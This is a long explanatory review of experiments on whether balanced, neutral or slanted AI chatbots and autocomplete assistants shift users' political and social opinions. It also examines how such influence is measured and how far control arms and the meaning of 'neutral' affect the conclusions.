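# Do balanced AI answers influence users' opinions less? Evidence from experiments

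## What "balanced" means and how opinion influence is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about politics and morals. Several experiments have found that people who write or talk with a model that favours one side of an issue tend to move towards that side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that full neutrality is out of reach, though they note that more neutral models seem the obvious remedy. To make an assistant more neutral, a developer might have it set out arguments from several sides, avoid the arguments altogether, or decline the question. Experiments can test whether any of these approaches influences opinions less, but the result depends a good deal on what the assistant wrote and what the researchers compared it with.

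### Five replies to one question

Americans are divided over whether cities should shift some police funding to social services. An assistant asked about this could reply in at least five ways, illustrated below with example wordings.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| One-sided response | Yes. Many emergency calls concern mental illness or homelessness, and social workers handle those better than armed officers. |
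| Balanced response | Supporters argue that social workers handle many calls better than armed officers. Opponents argue that smaller police budgets mean slower responses to violent crime. Reasonable people weigh these differently. |
| Neutral reply without arguments | City councils divide money between police and social services in their yearly budgets, and the split varies from city to city. |
| Default response | Shifting some funds can free officers for serious crime, though cities should plan the change carefully. |
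| Declined answer | I don't take positions on political questions. |

The default response is what the model writes without instructions about stance, so it could resemble any of the other four. The example in the table sounds moderate, but it accepts the supporters' case and leaves open only how to carry out the change.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked current models about 20 issues, including police funding. They collected default responses from five models with as little prompting as possible. They also had GPT 5.4 write one-sided responses for each side, and balanced responses made of one short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. "Balanced" here describes a format, and the researchers checked that the responses followed it. They define neutrality separately, by how far people on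 both sides approve of an answer ("maximum equal approval"). A refusal might show no slant and still do badly by that definition.

Other researchers use "neutral" more loosely. Fisher and colleagues list four ways to approximate neutrality in a single answer: refusing, avoiding the question while saying something related, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, and giving a biased answer that is labeled as biased. Each can go wrong in a different way. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model avoids the question by stating the current share, some readers will take that figure as an endorsement. Refusing makes a model's answers biased as a whole if it refuses questions from only one side.

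Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (2025) describes a small demonstration of the same ambiguity. Jonathan Stray, the lead researcher on the approval study, used a Llama model to produce three answers about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. One gave a definite verdict, one stressed the issue's complexity without taking a position, and one laid out arguments from both sides. An experimenter who wanted a neutral arm, meaning a group of participants whose model favours no side, could reasonably choose either of the last two.

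The choice changes what an experiment tests. A balanced response tests whether arguments on both sides leave average opinion unchanged. A reply without arguments gives the user little to react to, so unchanged opinions would not be very surprising. A default response tests the ordinary product, along with any slant it has. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this last kind, in which people in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. In the arm without a stance, the instructions told the model that its partner wanted to discuss whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, and asked it to keep its replies short and the conversation going. They contained nothing about presenting both sides. Frantzi and colleagues accurately call this arm "non-directive", but a reader could easily group it as "neutral AI" with experiments that used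 carefully paired arguments.

Fisher and colleagues distinguish neutrality of intent from neutrality of consequences. "Neutral arm" describes what an experiment's researchers intended when they set up the model. Only measurement can show how the model affected opinions.

### How many sides are enough

An answer with one paragraph for and one against may still leave out some views. The balanced response above, for example, omits the view of someone who wants more money for both the police and social services. A fuller kind of answer is called Overton-pluralistic, after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree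 with it. The paper defines a question's Overton window as the set of all its reasonable answers, and a response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains or synthesises the whole set.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* that models fall well short of this demanding standard. The researchers had about 1,200 Americans vote on one another's written opinions and grouped people who voted alike into viewpoints. A model's answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5 for representing their perspective. On gun control, the researchers identified six viewpoints. An answer that represented only "stricter laws" and a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33, even though about two thirds of participants held one of those two views. Across 60 questions, eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out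 of 1.

An answer that appears unslanted does not necessarily cover many views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with another team's ratings of political slant and found that answers that looked more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, a moderate negative correlation (r = −0.41). OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, ranked as the second most slanted model in the other team's comparison but had the best coverage on the political questions the two studies shared. A plausible explanation is that an answer can avoid looking slanted by saying less.

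Listing more views does not by itself make an answer balanced. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the example of car-free streets, where residents might want to expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep cars where they are. A model could generate a dozen positions and still miss one that residents hold. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge another danger, false balance, in which two positions of equal length can look equally well supported when they are not. They suggest stating the support for each answer, but add that models in 2024 struggled to do this. Because of false balance, an even answer could influence readers by pulling them away from a well-supported view they already held.

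### From ratings to a measure of influence

In the basic experiment, researchers ask participants to rate their opinion on a numbered scale, randomly assign them to groups called arms, let the people in most arms use an AI, and then ask the opinion question again. Random assignment makes the arms similar on average, including in their starting opinions, so a large difference at the end most likely comes from what happened during the experiment. People in the control arm don't use the AI, so researchers can estimate how opinions would have changed without it.

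They do move anyway. Frantzi and colleagues used a scale from 0 (feminism has "not gone far enough") to 10 (it has "gone too far"). Their control arm recorded a short spoken statement of their own views instead of talking to the model, so that the comparison would isolate the AI from the effect of thinking the subject over. This group still moved 0.22 points towards "not far enough". To find the influence of the AI, one has to subtract that movement:

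Directional shift = (mean change in the arm) − (mean change in the control arm)

The third column below shows the result of this subtraction for the average changes that Frantzi and colleagues report. The last column shows a different comparison, discussed in the next part.

| Arm | Mean change | Change minus control arm | Change minus no-stance arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no AI | −0.22 | 0 | +0.32 |
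| AI with no assigned stance | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0 |
| AI holding "not far enough" | −1.13 | −0.91 | −0.59 |
| AI holding "too far" | +0.18 | +0.40 | +0.72 |

The "too far" arm shows why subtracting the control arm's change matters. Opinions in the "too far" arm moved by only +0.18 on an 11-point scale, but the control arm moved in the opposite direction, so the difference between the two arms is +0.40. Frantzi and colleagues' regression estimates, which also adjust for each person's starting opinion, are close to these simple differences: −0.37, −0.96 and +0.38, each statistically distinguishable from zero.

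Ratings taken beforehand matter too, because random assignment makes the arms only approximately equal. The "too far" arm started 0.33 points higher than the control arm. By the end the gap was 0.72 points, and a researcher with only the final ratings would have attributed all of it to the AI.

Dropout can undo the benefit of randomisation if one arm loses different kinds of people from another. In the feminism experiment, 616 of the 870 participants who passed the first attention check were included in the analysis. Frantzi and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between arms, though the p-value (0.064) was fairly close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Many of the dropouts never opened the conversation page, which suggests technical problems more than dislike of what the AI said.

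### When the average hides the movement

A directional shift is an average, so movements in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 100 people talk to an assistant about police funding. Fifty move one point up the rating scale and fifty move one point down, while ratings in the control arm don't change. The mean change is (50 × 1 + 50 × (−1)) / 100 = 0, so the directional shift is zero. But the movement rate, the share of people who changed position in either direction, is 100%.

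A directional shift of zero can result from quite different changes. Suppose half the group started at 3 and half at 7. If the lower half moved to 2 and the upper half to 8, the conversations polarised the group, with people moving further towards the side they already held. If the lower half moved to 4 and the upper half to 6, the two camps drew together. Both cases have the same directional shift and the same movement rate, so telling them apart requires the starting positions. This matters especially for balanced answers, because they give each reader arguments for moving in either direction.

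The movement rate needs a control arm as much as the directional shift does, because some people give a different number the second time whatever happens in between. In the control arm of the feminism experiment, where people gave a spoken reflection, individual changes had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they scatter around their average) of 0.92 points. Among people who talked to the model with no stance, it was 1.49 points. The average change alone would not reveal this wider scatter. A standard deviation is only a rough substitute for a movement rate, though, because a few large changes can raise it as much as many small ones.

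Rating scales also can't record some changes in opinion at their ends. About 15% of the participants started at 0 or 10, where a rating can move in only one direction, so someone already at 0 who becomes more convinced will give the same number again. Frantzi and colleagues reran their analysis without the people near the ends, and the main results held.

### Why a neutral arm cannot replace a control arm

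Many experiments compare a slanted assistant with a neutral one but have no control arm. They can show that the slant made a difference, but not how much the neutral assistant influenced anyone. If S, N and C are the mean changes in the slanted, neutral and control arms, the two directional shifts are S − C and N − C. The difference between them is S − N, which doesn't depend on C. A gap of 0.6 points could therefore come from slanted and neutral shifts of 0.6 and 0, 0.9 and 0.3, or 0.3 and −0.3, respectively.

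The last column of the table above shows how misleading it can be to use an AI with no stance as the baseline. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, the "too far" arm looks more persuasive than the "not far enough" arm when both are compared with the AI with no stance (differences of 0.72 and 0.59 points), but less persuasive when both are compared with the control arm (0.40 and 0.91). Participants who used the AI with no stance had themselves moved towards "not far enough", so using them as the baseline overstates the effect of the "too far" arm and understates that of the other.

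An experiment without a control arm can still show whether users of a neutral assistant end up with different opinions from users of a slanted one, which might be all a developer choosing between the two needs to know. But it can't show that the neutral assistant influenced people less, let alone that it had no influence.

### Being swayed and learning something

Measuring a shift in opinion accurately doesn't show whether anything went wrong in producing it. Suppose two people each move from 5 to 3 on police funding. One has read an accurate account of a city that tried the policy and finds it relevant. The other has read an answer that left out every failure. Both count as −2 in the average, because a rating scale doesn't record why people changed their ratings.

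Stray has argued that zero influence is the wrong target. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, he holds that better facts and arguments ought to persuade people, and that an AI built never to change anyone's mind would have to lie, outright or by omission. His argument is strongest where evidence can settle the question. It is weaker on questions such as carbon taxes or abortion, where people who agree on the facts may still disagree about what to do, and where there is no agreed way to judge which side's arguments are better. Most experiments on balanced answers use questions like these, although facts are relevant to them too.

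Researchers can ask participants directly whether they learned something new. In the feminism experiment, 213 of the 452 people who talked to the AI (47%) said they had. These answers do not show whether the new information was true or whether it changed their ratings. They also do not show whether some people had held a view all along and felt freer to report it after hearing the AI defend it, a possibility that Frantzi and colleagues raise.

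The same problem makes slant hard to judge. If people who read a balanced response move towards one side on average, the model may have written that side's paragraph more skilfully, or that side may have stronger arguments. Frantzi and colleagues concede that their own lopsided result may reflect a shortage of coherent, widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far, compared with arguments for the opposite view, whatever tendencies GPT-4o acquired in training.

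## Writing with an opinionated assistant

Email programs and word processors now suggest how to finish a sentence, so a language model can influence people who never ask it a question. Earlier researchers had found that biased suggestions could change film and restaurant reviews. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such suggestions could also change opinions on a public issue. Several of these researchers have since extended the design to other topics and reanalysed the data.

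### The social media experiment

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. On a mock Reddit discussion page, each person saw a post asking whether social media is good for society, then wrote a reply of at least five sentences. The researchers chose this topic because people have mixed views on it and are willing to think it over. They caution that the results may not apply to topics where opinions are more entrenched.

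The 507 people in the control group wrote without help. Another 508 had an assistant that suggested arguments that social media is good for society, and 491 had one that suggested arguments that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused, the software sent the text so far to GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and a suggested continuation appeared in grey about a second and a half later. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, request another, or keep typing.

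The researchers created the slant with hidden instructions. They first instructed the model, in a line before the writer's text, to explain why social media is good (or bad). But when a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model continued the writer's argument, so they added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence that repeated which side to argue. Raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. The share fell to 62% when the model finished a sentence the writer had begun.

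This slant is much stronger than most products are likely to have. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know how much influence was possible, so their results don't measure the effect of an ordinary autocomplete tool.

### Effects on the posts and on opinions

A separate group of 500 judges labelled the sentences in the posts as arguing that social media is good for society, bad, both, or neither. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that it is bad and 28% that it is good. Compared with the control group, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

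After the writing task, participants answered a survey question on whether social media is, overall, good for society. The table shows how far each arm's average differed from the control arm's, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean a more favourable view of social media.

| Outcome | Assistant arguing "good" | Assistant arguing "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion expressed in the post | +0.5 | −0.5 |
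| Opinion in the later survey | +0.22 | −0.19 |

In the survey, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

The assistants changed the posts more than twice as much as the survey answers. Convenience probably explains some of the gap, since a paid participant in a hurry may accept a sentence without believing it. Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control arm by 0.38 points on a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), compared with 0.20 points for people who took four to six minutes. But the effect was still clear among slower writers, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% of sentences whole.

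Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because they worried that people would feel committed to their first answer. Instead, they relied on random assignment to even out starting opinions. At the end, they asked participants what they had believed before taking part, and even these answers leaned towards the assistant's side, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, which would make it harder for them to notice any influence.

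Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those who held the opposite view, 30% disagreed and more than half agreed. Developers therefore can't establish that a writing assistant is balanced by asking its users.

### More topics, and a list of the same arguments

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a larger follow-up, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, in *Science Advances*. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

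In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group had no help. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour standardized tests. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing and got no suggestions. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who had no help, or about an eighth of the distance between a firm no and a firm yes.

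The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, although Dolan does not report how much weaker. This makes it unlikely that people changed their minds only because they read new arguments. However, the two groups' conditions differed in several ways. The list appeared once, before people started writing, while the suggestions kept appearing during the writing and continued whatever the person had just typed. The comparison can't separate the effect of writing with the arguments from the effect of seeing them repeatedly or at the right moment.

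About 30% of the people given the biased suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is not randomised, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. But Jakesch and colleagues found that writers who disagree with an assistant accept less of its text. If that was also true here, the people who accepted nothing probably started out further than average from the position the suggestions supported, and the comparison would understate how far they moved.

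The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, which Jakesch and colleagues had not done. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. Opinions again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, even when the researchers warned people about the bias, but did not move this way in the control group. The effect is therefore not limited to social media or to one older model.

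Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from the death penalty task. When a participant typed "In my view", the model continued the sentence by claiming that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The claim therefore appeared as the participant's own belief, whereas a chatbot would have presented it as its own answer. About three quarters of the people with AI help still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

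Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to find the psychological cause, and listed three possibilities. People might adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, to avoid the discomfort of contradicting it (cognitive dissonance). They might infer their opinions from their own text, much as an outside reader would (self-perception). Or the suggestions might make one side's arguments come to mind more easily (biased scanning).

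### How suggestions steer an essay

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the writing process. They gave 19 people the social media task with one of the two slanted assistants, then interviewed them while replaying recordings of their writing sessions. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment.

The interviews suggest that writers respond to the assistant in three steps. First, a suggestion appears while the writer is still thinking, and the writer stops to read it. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writer then decides whether to accept the text, usually by asking whether they agree with it. Finally, the writer rewords it or adds a personal example, but often keeps its main idea.

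One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Writers felt in control because they could reject any sentence they disliked, but they couldn't choose which arguments the assistant suggested. Even a rejected suggestion could affect what they wrote about. Two people who disliked the suggestions they read wrote counterarguments on the same topic.

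Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the logs by sorting the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness and global connections. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't) were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on that topic. For a topic that would otherwise appear in 10% of essays, this would be an increase to about 31%. When the researchers counted only text that people had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise the 10% to about 15%.

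These ratios probably overstate the influence of the suggestions. The model continued whatever the person had written, so someone who had started a sentence about addiction was more likely to receive a suggestion about it. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. The differences between the randomly assigned arms are better evidence. Compared with the control arm, people with the critical assistant gave more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with friends and family. Both groups also covered a narrower range of subjects than people who wrote alone.

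A model can influence which subjects an essay covers as well as which side it takes. If an assistant offered one argument for social media and one against, both about teenagers' mental health, its stance would be balanced, but it could still lead people to write about teenagers and leave out, say, small businesses that depend on social media for customers.

### No arm had balanced suggestions

As far as the published accounts show, none of the experiments so far in this section tested balanced suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues compared two slanted assistants with no assistant, and Bhat and colleagues used the same two slants. In the arms of the 2026 experiments that Dolan and Science News describe, participants got slanted suggestions, a slanted list, or no help. These experiments provide good evidence that slanted suggestions move opinions compared with writing alone, but they don't show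 whether balanced suggestions would move opinions less.

In a debriefing after the experiment, Jakesch and colleagues gave participants a link to a nonpartisan overview of the pros and cons of social media, the nearest thing to a balanced response in their work. They asked for comments on the research but do not report asking again for opinions on social media.

Their results do allow a rough guess about how mixing suggestions from both sides would affect mean opinion. The favourable assistant moved survey answers by +0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by −0.19, an average of +0.015. If mixed suggestions had the average of the two separate effects, they would leave mean opinion almost unchanged.

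No participant saw suggestions that argued both sides. Even if the average change in opinion were near zero, individual opinions could still shift a lot in opposite directions. Writers tend to accept suggestions they already agree with. A supporter of social media who received arguments from both sides might use the favourable ones and skip the rest, and a critic might do the reverse. Both would then write more one-sided posts than they would have written alone. If people adjust their opinions to fit what they write, balanced suggestions could polarise them. But the suggestions could instead bring opinions closer together if it matters more which arguments come to mind, since each writer would at least read the other side's case.

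Balance is also harder to define for autocomplete suggestions than for chatbot answers. A chatbot can write one paragraph for each side, but an autocomplete tool has to finish a sentence that begins "In my view". It could alternate between sides from one suggestion to the next, or offer two different endings at once. Bhat and colleagues propose something close to the second option, with assistants showing several alternatives. They also recommend that suggestions likely to change a writer's stance appear less often and in a sidebar, away from the cursor. They did not test these designs.

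### Essays that take no side

Most people who write with AI use an ordinary chat assistant with no hidden instruction to argue for one side. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked.

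Of the 55 participants, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and used the model for little more than information or advice, or not at all. This group consisted of people who estimated that the model had written less than 40% of their text and whose chat records supported that estimate. The other 27 had the model generate much of the essay.

GPT-4o then labelled each essay as arguing for, arguing against, or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. For example, if 20 of every 100 essays written without AI were neutral, about 34 of every 100 essays by heavy users would be.

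Abdulhai and colleagues randomised access to the model, but participants decided how heavily to use it, so the finding is weaker evidence than their term "randomized controlled trial" might suggest. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write for them, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but would dilute any effect of heavy use. The groups are also small, and the paper gives two different p-values for the result (0.017 and below 0.036), both under the usual cut-off of 0.05.

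Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-written essays fail to convey what users think. Their questionnaires offer some indirect support, since heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice than the control group did. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. But the researchers did not ask participants to rate their own opinion on money and happiness, so they could not compare it with the position each essay took.

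In another part of the study, three models revised essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. These revisions tended to move towards support for the technology rather than towards the middle. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. A model told to revise for grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently, which turned the student's doubt about whether to adopt the cars into a condition for adopting them.

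A move towards neutrality can change what people express as much as a move towards one side can. Suppose 100 people write without AI, and 40 argue that money brings happiness, 40 argue that it doesn't, and 20 stay neutral. With heavy AI use, the numbers might be 33, 33 and 34. If an essay for counts as +1, an essay against as −1 and a neutral essay as 0, the average is zero both times, so there is no directional shift, but 14 fewer people have taken a side. Some of them may have been persuaded that the question has no simple answer, while others may still hold a firm opinion that their essay doesn't express.

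## Partisan chatbots compared with a neutral one

None of the autocomplete experiments compared a slanted AI with a neutral one. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 299 Americans recruited through Prolific, 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans. The final version, from 2025, replaces "AI" with "LLMs" in the title and corrects a few numbers. Fisher later led the paper arguing that full political neutrality is impossible.

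The researchers randomly assigned 95 people to a liberal chatbot, 93 to a conservative one and 111 to a neutral one. Everyone did two tasks without knowing that the chatbot might be slanted.

### How the researchers made the three models

All three chatbots were GPT-3.5 Turbo, with different hidden instructions placed before every message a participant sent. In the first task, the liberal version had to respond as "a radical left US Democrat" who supported or opposed the topic, and the conservative version mirrored this. Both had to keep answers brief and avoid using the first person or naming a party or ideology. The neutral version had to respond as "a neutral US citizen" who felt neutral about the topic.

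The researchers tried several wordings and read the answers, looking for a slant that was clear but not too obvious. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. They chose the word "radical" because it had a strong effect on the test results and made the slant less obvious than the alternatives did.

The two slanted models scored on the expected sides of the test. The neutral model declined to answer 76% of the items, compared with 6% and 0% for the slanted models. The test therefore confirms the slants but shows little about whether the neutral model is balanced, since declining to answer most items is different from answering them evenly.

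The third chatbot in Petrova's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (2025) had instructions too, so its answers were not default responses. Petrova calls it a "neutral base model", which could suggest that it had no instructions.

### Forming an opinion on an unfamiliar topic

The researchers chose obscure topics so that few participants would already have firm views. Each participant discussed one topic that conservatives tend to support and one that liberals tend to support. The conservative topics were covenant marriage (a form of marriage with stricter rules for divorce) and unilateralism in foreign policy. The liberal topics were the Lacey Act of 1900, which bans trade in illegally taken wildlife and plants, and multifamily zoning, which allows buildings with several homes.

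Participants rated a statement such as "I support laws that expand multifamily zoning" on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know enough to say". They then sent the chatbot between 3 and 20 messages and rated the statement again. In about 81% of first messages, participants only asked what the topic was.

Fisher and colleagues reproduce a sample conversation in which a Democrat asked the conservative model about multifamily zoning. Before the conversation, the participant's answer on the topic was "I don't know enough to say". The model responded with warnings about overcrowding, traffic and lower property values. When the participant asked for the other side of the argument, the reply mentioned affordable housing and diversity but still added that supporters "often overlook the negative impact on community cohesion and property values". After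 the conversation, the participant's answer was "disagree".

The researchers compared the arms using ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes with ranked categories, and analysed each party separately. In the table below, a positive coefficient means that people moved further in the conservative direction than members of the same party who used the neutral model, and a negative one means that they moved further in the liberal direction.

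| Topic and participants | Liberal model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative topic, Democrats | −0.85 (p = 0.02) | +0.98 (p < 0.01) |
| Conservative topic, Republicans | −0.79 (p = 0.03) | +0.19 (p = 0.58) |
| Liberal topic, Democrats | +0.01 (p = 0.98) | +1.44 (p < 0.01) |
| Liberal topic, Republicans | +0.20 (p = 0.56) | +1.42 (p < 0.01) |

These coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. A value of 0.98 means the odds of a more conservative change were about 2.7 times those in the neutral arm, and 1.44 means they were about 4.2 times as high.

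People often moved towards the views of a model slanted against their own party. Democrats moved towards the conservative model on both kinds of topic, and Republicans moved towards the liberal model on the conservative topics. But some people did not change their views. One Democrat argued with the conservative model about unilateralism, got much the same answer each time, and finished at "strongly disagree", where they had started.

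The liberal model made no measurable difference on the liberal topics for participants of either party. The explanation depends on the results in the neutral arm, discussed below.

### Dividing a city budget

In the other task, participants played a mayor with leftover money to divide among public safety, veteran services, school education and welfare. The researchers treated the first two as conservative priorities and the last two as liberal ones. Participants entered an initial division in percentages, asked the chatbot for advice, and then entered a final division. The researchers instructed the slanted models to favour their side's two sectors.

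One Republican began by allocating 30% each to education, public safety and veterans, and 10% to welfare. The liberal model recommended education and welfare. The participant objected that welfare encourages people to live off it instead of getting a job, but then raised education to 40% and welfare to 20%, cut public safety to 10%, and left veterans at 30%.

Fisher and colleagues tested each sector with an analysis of variance, which checks whether the average change differs among the three arms. They then used Dunnett's test, which compares each slanted arm with the neutral one and adjusts for making two comparisons. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot opposed their party. The p-values are for the comparison with the neutral arm.

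| Sector | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (p < 0.01) | +5.0 (p = 0.03) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (p = 0.08) | +3.4 (p = 0.06) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (p = 0.13) | −6.6 (p < 0.01) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (p < 0.01) | −1.8 (p = 0.60) |

All eight changes followed the model's slant, but only four differed significantly from the neutral arm (p < 0.05). When the slant matched the participant's party, all eight did. The eight comparisons are not independent, however, because money added to one sector has to come out of another.

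The changes in the table are average differences between before and after, without the neutral arm's change subtracted. Democrats gave public safety 3 points more after talking to the conservative model, but this change was not clearly different from the neutral arm's. Democrats who talked to the neutral model may also have given it somewhat more, or individual changes may have varied too much to tell. The researchers show the neutral arm's changes in a chart but don't print the numbers.

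The margins of error in the paper look wrong. The 95% confidence interval for that 3-point rise is 2.8 to 3.2. With roughly 46 Democrats in the arm, an interval this narrow would require nearly all of them to have raised public safety by about 1.5 to 4.5 points, but individual changes can be much larger, as with the Republican in the example, who cut it by 20. The p-values are probably a better guide to how certain the results are.

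The researchers also had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations and found no significant difference between the arms (p = 0.07). The framing did differ. For instance, the conservative model's messages had more about security and safety, while the liberal model's messages put more emphasis on fairness and equality.

### Noticing the slant and knowing about AI

After both tasks, the researchers asked participants whether the models had seemed biased. Among people with a slanted model, 54% said "likely yes" or "definitely yes", so nearly half missed the slant even though the model had been instructed to be "radical". The paper's counts imply that about 17 of the 111 people with the neutral model (15%) also called it biased.

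Fisher and colleagues conclude that the chatbots influenced people who noticed the slant about as much as people who didn't, but their test supports this only weakly. They added a single term for correct detection to the regression, which shows whether people who noticed the slant moved further in the conservative or liberal direction overall. But resisting a liberal model and resisting a conservative one affect opinion in opposite directions, so the two effects could cancel out. To find out whether noticing reduces influence, they would have needed to estimate each slant's effect separately for people who noticed it and people who didn't. They do caution that the analysis may have had too few people, and that detection came after the conversation and so could be a result of it.

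Their more hopeful finding, that knowledge of AI protects people, has the same problem. About a third of Democrats and nearly half of Republicans said they knew more about AI than most people. On the conservative topics, Democrats who said this moved further in the liberal direction than other Democrats (−0.79, p = 0.01). The researchers read this as a smaller effect of the slant. But the statistical term for AI knowledge applies to people in all three arms, and adding it barely changed the estimated effects of the slanted models. The other three opinion comparisons showed no significant difference, and two of the eight budget comparisons reached only the looser cut-off of 0.10. The final version calls the finding correlational and a hypothesis for further research.

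*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested awareness of bias more directly by telling a randomly chosen group of people that ChatGPT was politically biased before ChatGPT tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. The warning made the model less persuasive. This doesn't quite contradict Fisher and colleagues, since a warning before a conversation may work differently from a suspicion that forms during it.

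### What happened in the neutral arm

The neutral model was instructed to "feel neutral" about the topic in the opinion task and to give advice as a neutral citizen in the budget task. Neither instruction required it to give arguments on both sides. Some participants asked for pros and cons and may have received something like a balanced response, but others got only facts.

The sample conversation from this arm shows that plain facts can be one-sided. A Democrat who didn't know enough to rate the Lacey Act asked what it was, whether prosecutors still used it, and how big a problem illegal wildlife trade is. The model answered that the trade is a significant global issue that threatens the survival of many species. The participant's final rating was "agree". The model gave no opinion of the law and no arguments for or against it, but it described the harm the law is meant to prevent and none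 of the law's drawbacks.

After talking to the neutral model, Republicans moved on average towards support on the conservative topics, while Democrats moved towards opposition. On the liberal topics, both parties moved towards support, which the researchers had not expected. The paper plots these averages without giving the numbers. The only averages it prints for the neutral model come from a pilot study, in which five Democrats and five Republicans finished at 1.2 and 2.2 respectively on the liberal topics, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those groups are too small to rely on, and the paper doesn't give their starting averages.

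Some of this movement came from the survey's design. The survey scored "I don't know enough to say" as zero before the chat and removed that option afterwards, so everyone who had chosen it had to move at least one point, even if they had learned nothing from the chatbot. This probably affected many people, because between 53% and 75% of participants in each party said they had no prior knowledge of the topics.

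Both parties moved towards support on the liberal topics. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people had no party line to follow on such obscure issues. A conservative might come to like the Lacey Act because it punishes criminals, for example. Alternatively, the neutral model's answers may have leaned liberal, as models given no stance sometimes do, or most people might support these policies after reading any accurate description of them. The forced choice can't explain the shift, and a general habit of agreeing with survey statements doesn't explain it well, since Democrats moved towards disagreement on the conservative topics.

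A group that read a short encyclopedia entry instead of using the chatbot would have helped to separate these explanations. A group that only answered the question twice would have shown the effect of the survey. The experiment had neither group, so its comparisons leave out any influence the neutral model had.

On the liberal topics, the coefficients near zero mean that people ended up with much the same views whether they had talked to the neutral model or the "radical left" one. Fisher and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, because people in the neutral arm had already moved to a moderately liberal position. But a moderate average should leave some room on the scale for further movement. Among people with no prior knowledge of the topic, the liberal model's coefficients were −0.58 for Democrats and −0.64 for Republicans. Both are in the expected direction but neither is statistically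 significant, so the liberal model may have had some extra effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

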